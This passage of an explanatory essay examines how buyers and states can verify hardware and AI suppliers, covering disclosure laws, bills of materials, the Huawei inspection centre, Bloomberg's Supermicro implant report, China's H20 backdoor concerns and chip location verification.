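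The Act imposes further duties on developers of models trained with more than about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcing this threshold relies on developers' own reports.

No general US federal law requires suppliers to publish bills of materials, but some suppliers must give them to a customer or regulator. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) says that contractors interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, will need to document components throughout their supply chain. Makers of internet-connected medical devices submit a software bill of materials to the Food and Drug Administration when they seek approval.

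California goes further on public disclosure. Under a law in force since January 2026, the largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to a state office. They may redact trade secrets and security details from the public documents, but they must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can still ask for the missing passages. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets.

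Other customers get what they negotiate. The law firm Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to demand an AI bill of materials, notice before a vendor changes a model, and the right to audit. If a vendor won't disclose something, the firm suggests depositing it with a third party, having an outside specialist review it, or releasing it in stages under stricter confidentiality. It also warns that a vendor's own statements may not be enough for serious litigation or a forensic investigation. Large customers can insist on such terms more easily than small ones, whose only option may be to change vendors. In the small survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% reported doing so over trust or compliance problems.

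### Three kinds of missing evidence

A buyer who asks for evidence and doesn't get it needs to know why. The supplier may have the evidence and refuse to share it, or it may never have been recorded. The buyer may also be asking for something that no known test can establish.

| Missing evidence | Public disclosure | Confidential inspector | Better record-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withheld** | | | |
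| Chip layouts | Helps the few who can image chips | Helps | Adds little |
| Firmware source code | Helps | Helps, if the inspector can rebuild the firmware | Adds little |
| Key-handling records | Risky, because attackers can read them too | Helps | Helps if the records have gaps |
| Training data | Helps, but may breach privacy or copyright | Helps | Helps if the history is incomplete |
| Audit reports | Helps | Helps | Adds little |
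| **Never recorded** | | | |
| An undocumented data change | Nothing to disclose | Helps only if an earlier copy survives | Prevents the next gap |
| Unlogged access to a system | Nothing to disclose | May find indirect traces | Prevents the next gap |
| **Not settled by any known test** | | | |
| Intent behind a flaw | May reveal incriminating messages | May find them too | May preserve them |
| A dormant function | More people can look for it | May find it but can't rule it out | Doesn't help |
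| A secret legal order | The law may forbid it | The inspector may be under the same law | May expose the order's effects |

Evidence that a supplier withholds is the easiest to obtain, because an inspector can read it without publishing it. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in England where staff with British security clearance examined its unpublished source code. A board led by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later supervised the work, and in 2019 it said it could give only limited assurance. The inspectors had found serious defects, which the NCSC attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. They also had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in British networks, partly because Huawei could not reliably repeat its builds.

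An inspector of NVIDIA's firmware would face the same difficulty. Reading the source code would be of limited use unless the inspector could also compile it and get the same digest that customers' GPUs report. NVIDIA would have to give the inspector access to its build tools as well as its code.

An inspector can't recover a record that nobody made. Foley & Lardner describes a factory whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after a vendor update. Without a history of the model and its data, the factory may never learn whether an attacker tampered with the tool or the model got worse on its own. The vendor can reconstruct the history from memory, but that is testimony and is open to the usual doubts. Logging has to begin before the incident, on a system that the people being monitored can't edit.

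Evidence about intent comes more from people than from code. The firmware alone can't show why AMI's undocumented memory interface was there, but an email from the programmer might. A court order can leave even less evidence, because everyone who knows of it may have to stay silent. A transparency log could still reveal an extra release, but not the reason for it.

Suppliers also benefit when buyers confuse these categories. A vendor can truthfully say that no test could prove its chip free of dormant functions, and use that to avoid releasing an audit report it already has.

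### Bloomberg's report of implanted server chips

In October 2018, *The Big Hack* in Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server motherboards at factories in China, and that the chips gave attackers a way into the servers. It said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg attributed its account to 17 people, nearly all of them anonymous.

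Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the allegation in unusual detail. Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro then hired an investigations firm to test a sample of current and older boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon. The firm found no malicious hardware. Supermicro announced the result but did not publish the full report.

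Joe FitzPatrick, one of the few experts named in the article, later said that its details were uncomfortably close to hypothetical examples he had given the reporter. He also reviewed Eclypsium's attack for CNN.

Bloomberg stood by the story and in 2021 published a second article, *The Long Hack*, which cited some named sources. It reported that US officials had investigated Supermicro products for years and had warned some companies about them. Supermicro rejected that account too. Bloomberg did not provide an altered board for outsiders to examine with either article.

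Other research shows that such an attack could work, but not that it happened. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a small component on a Supermicro board could alter the management controller's firmware as it loaded. Binarly's later findings about Supermicro's signature checks don't support the story either, since an intruder who can install altered firmware has less need for an extra chip.

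Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is withheld, if it exists. Bloomberg has its notes and sources, US agencies may have investigation files, and Supermicro has its investigators' report. The best evidence would be an altered board with a record of who had held it since its discovery. Without that record, Supermicro could reasonably say that anyone might have added the chip. If the companies found such boards and scrapped them without keeping records, no disclosure could now replace that evidence.

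The fact that no altered board has surfaced publicly doesn't refute the story by itself, and how much it counts depends on how likely one was to surface. If implants had reached dozens of companies, many engineers would have had the chance and motive to find one, so eight years without a public example makes that version harder to believe. But a handful of altered servers could easily have gone unnoticed, and the investigators' sample could have missed them too.

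### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a less powerful GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025, and in July NVIDIA said it would resume deliveries. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely.

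The regulator gave two grounds in its statement, which TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes at length. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature". The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain and to submit supporting documents. Its statement contained no firmware analysis, network recording or test of an H20.

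The point about lawmakers was true. A bill called the Chip Security Act, introduced that May, would require location checks on exported chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known location sends a challenge to the GPU, and the GPU signs its reply with its identity key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

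distance ≤ 300 km × delay in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. However, the calculation locates the key used to reply, so a thief who had extracted the key could answer from Singapore while the GPU worked in Beijing.

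A bill that would require tracking is not evidence that NVIDIA had already built it into the H20. If anything, lawmakers would have had less reason to require tracking if they knew the chips already had it.

NVIDIA answered in August 2025. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs contain none of these and argues that such functions would help hackers. It cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in official access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The article recommends "independent validation" as good practice but gives no results of any for the H20. It explains why a backdoor would be bad for NVIDIA and its customers, but doesn't address whether a government could compel the company to add one and keep it secret.

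By mid-August, Beijing had urged companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). This is consistent with either a security concern or a policy of promoting Chinese chips.

NVIDIA later developed its own location software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional program that customers would install, which estimates a GPU's position from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA intended it first for the newer Blackwell chips and was considering support for the H20's Hopper generation. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that in late November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some specialist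 AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies which chips the companies have and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department.

These developments support part of what the regulator said, since NVIDIA evidently could build location checks on its chips' existing identity keys. They don't show that the H20 sold in 2025 contained a hidden tracker, and they have no bearing on remote shutdown. NVIDIA distinguishes software that a customer knowingly installs from a function hidden in a chip. The distinction holds even when NVIDIA makes the software a condition of doing business, though the customer then has less choice.

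| Party | Evidence it published | Evidence that would strengthen its case |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Accounts from mostly anonymous sources | An altered board, with X-rays and a record of who had held it |
| Apple, Amazon and Supermicro | Detailed denials and a summary of outside tests | The full test report, including how many boards the investigators examined and how they chose them |
| China's regulator | A statement citing US lawmakers and unnamed experts | A demonstration on an H20 that other laboratories could repeat |
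| NVIDIA | A denial and general arguments | Inspection of its firmware, build tools and layouts by experts whom Beijing accepts |

In the H20 dispute, China's regulator could prove its case with one working demonstration. NVIDIA can't prove that the chip has no hidden function, but inspection could rule out many ways of hiding one. Chinese operators could also run the chips in a building with no outside connection and record all internal traffic. Remote commands couldn't reach the chips there, but a hidden function could still activate on a certain date or in response to a trigger in ordinary data.

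Nobody has publicly demonstrated a shutdown function in NVIDIA's chips, but this is only weak evidence for NVIDIA's position, because such a function might leave no trace until somebody used it. NVIDIA has not published proof that its chips lack one, which is equally weak evidence for the regulator's position, since no chipmaker could supply that proof.

### Evidence for a rival state

An ordinary customer has reasons to believe NVIDIA that a rival state lacks. The customer can sue for breach of contract or buy from someone else, and NVIDIA would lose a great deal of business if it were caught lying. A rival state has to ask what NVIDIA would do under orders from Washington, and these incentives would not settle that question. The customer may accept a valid certificate, a matching baseline and an audit report, but all three depend on a company that the rival state's adversary can compel.

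The same evidence can reassure one government and alarm another. Location reports from Fleet Intelligence are useful to the Commerce Department because NVIDIA, a company under US law, runs the system, and Beijing has the same reason to distrust them. That hasn't stopped trade altogether. US chipmakers have received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including NVIDIA's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), but this doesn't show how many chips Beijing will let companies buy.

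States have usually handled such distrust with inspection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards, which combine accounts of nuclear material with site visits and environmental samples, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors routinely visit declared plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 with no verification system.

Joint inspection of AI chips would need experts from both sides to choose samples at random, compare images of them with the layout and rebuild the firmware. The imaging would destroy the samples and still couldn't rule out every trojan. NVIDIA would also have to show its most valuable designs to a country that wants to compete with it. US export rules cover the technology for designing advanced chips as well as the chips, so NVIDIA would probably need US government permission. A neutral laboratory could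 reduce the risk of leaks, but both governments would have to trust its staff.

Even a successful inspection may not change a government's decision. The Russian security company Kaspersky opened a centre in Switzerland in 2018 where governments and customers could review its source code. In 2024 the United States banned sales of its software, citing the Russian government's power over the company rather than any backdoor reviewers had found.

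Open hardware would avoid the problem of trade secrets, because both states could read the design and have it made in factories they trust. But somebody would first have to design a competitive AI chip and give the design away. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect new verification chips to take six to ten years, and warn that open designs would take longer because states would have to agree on them. Publishing a design also would not answer Huang's objection that nobody can easily confirm that a finished processor matches it.

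Both approaches look more practical for a small monitoring device than for a GPU. The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose, which records hashes of a data centre's traffic, needs far less circuitry and would reveal few of the chipmaker's secrets. Such devices could also be cheap enough to destroy in quantity. If one side supplied 20 and the other took apart 19 at random, a single altered device would have a 1-in-20 chance of escaping detection and being used, provided that the inspectors could recognise the alteration.
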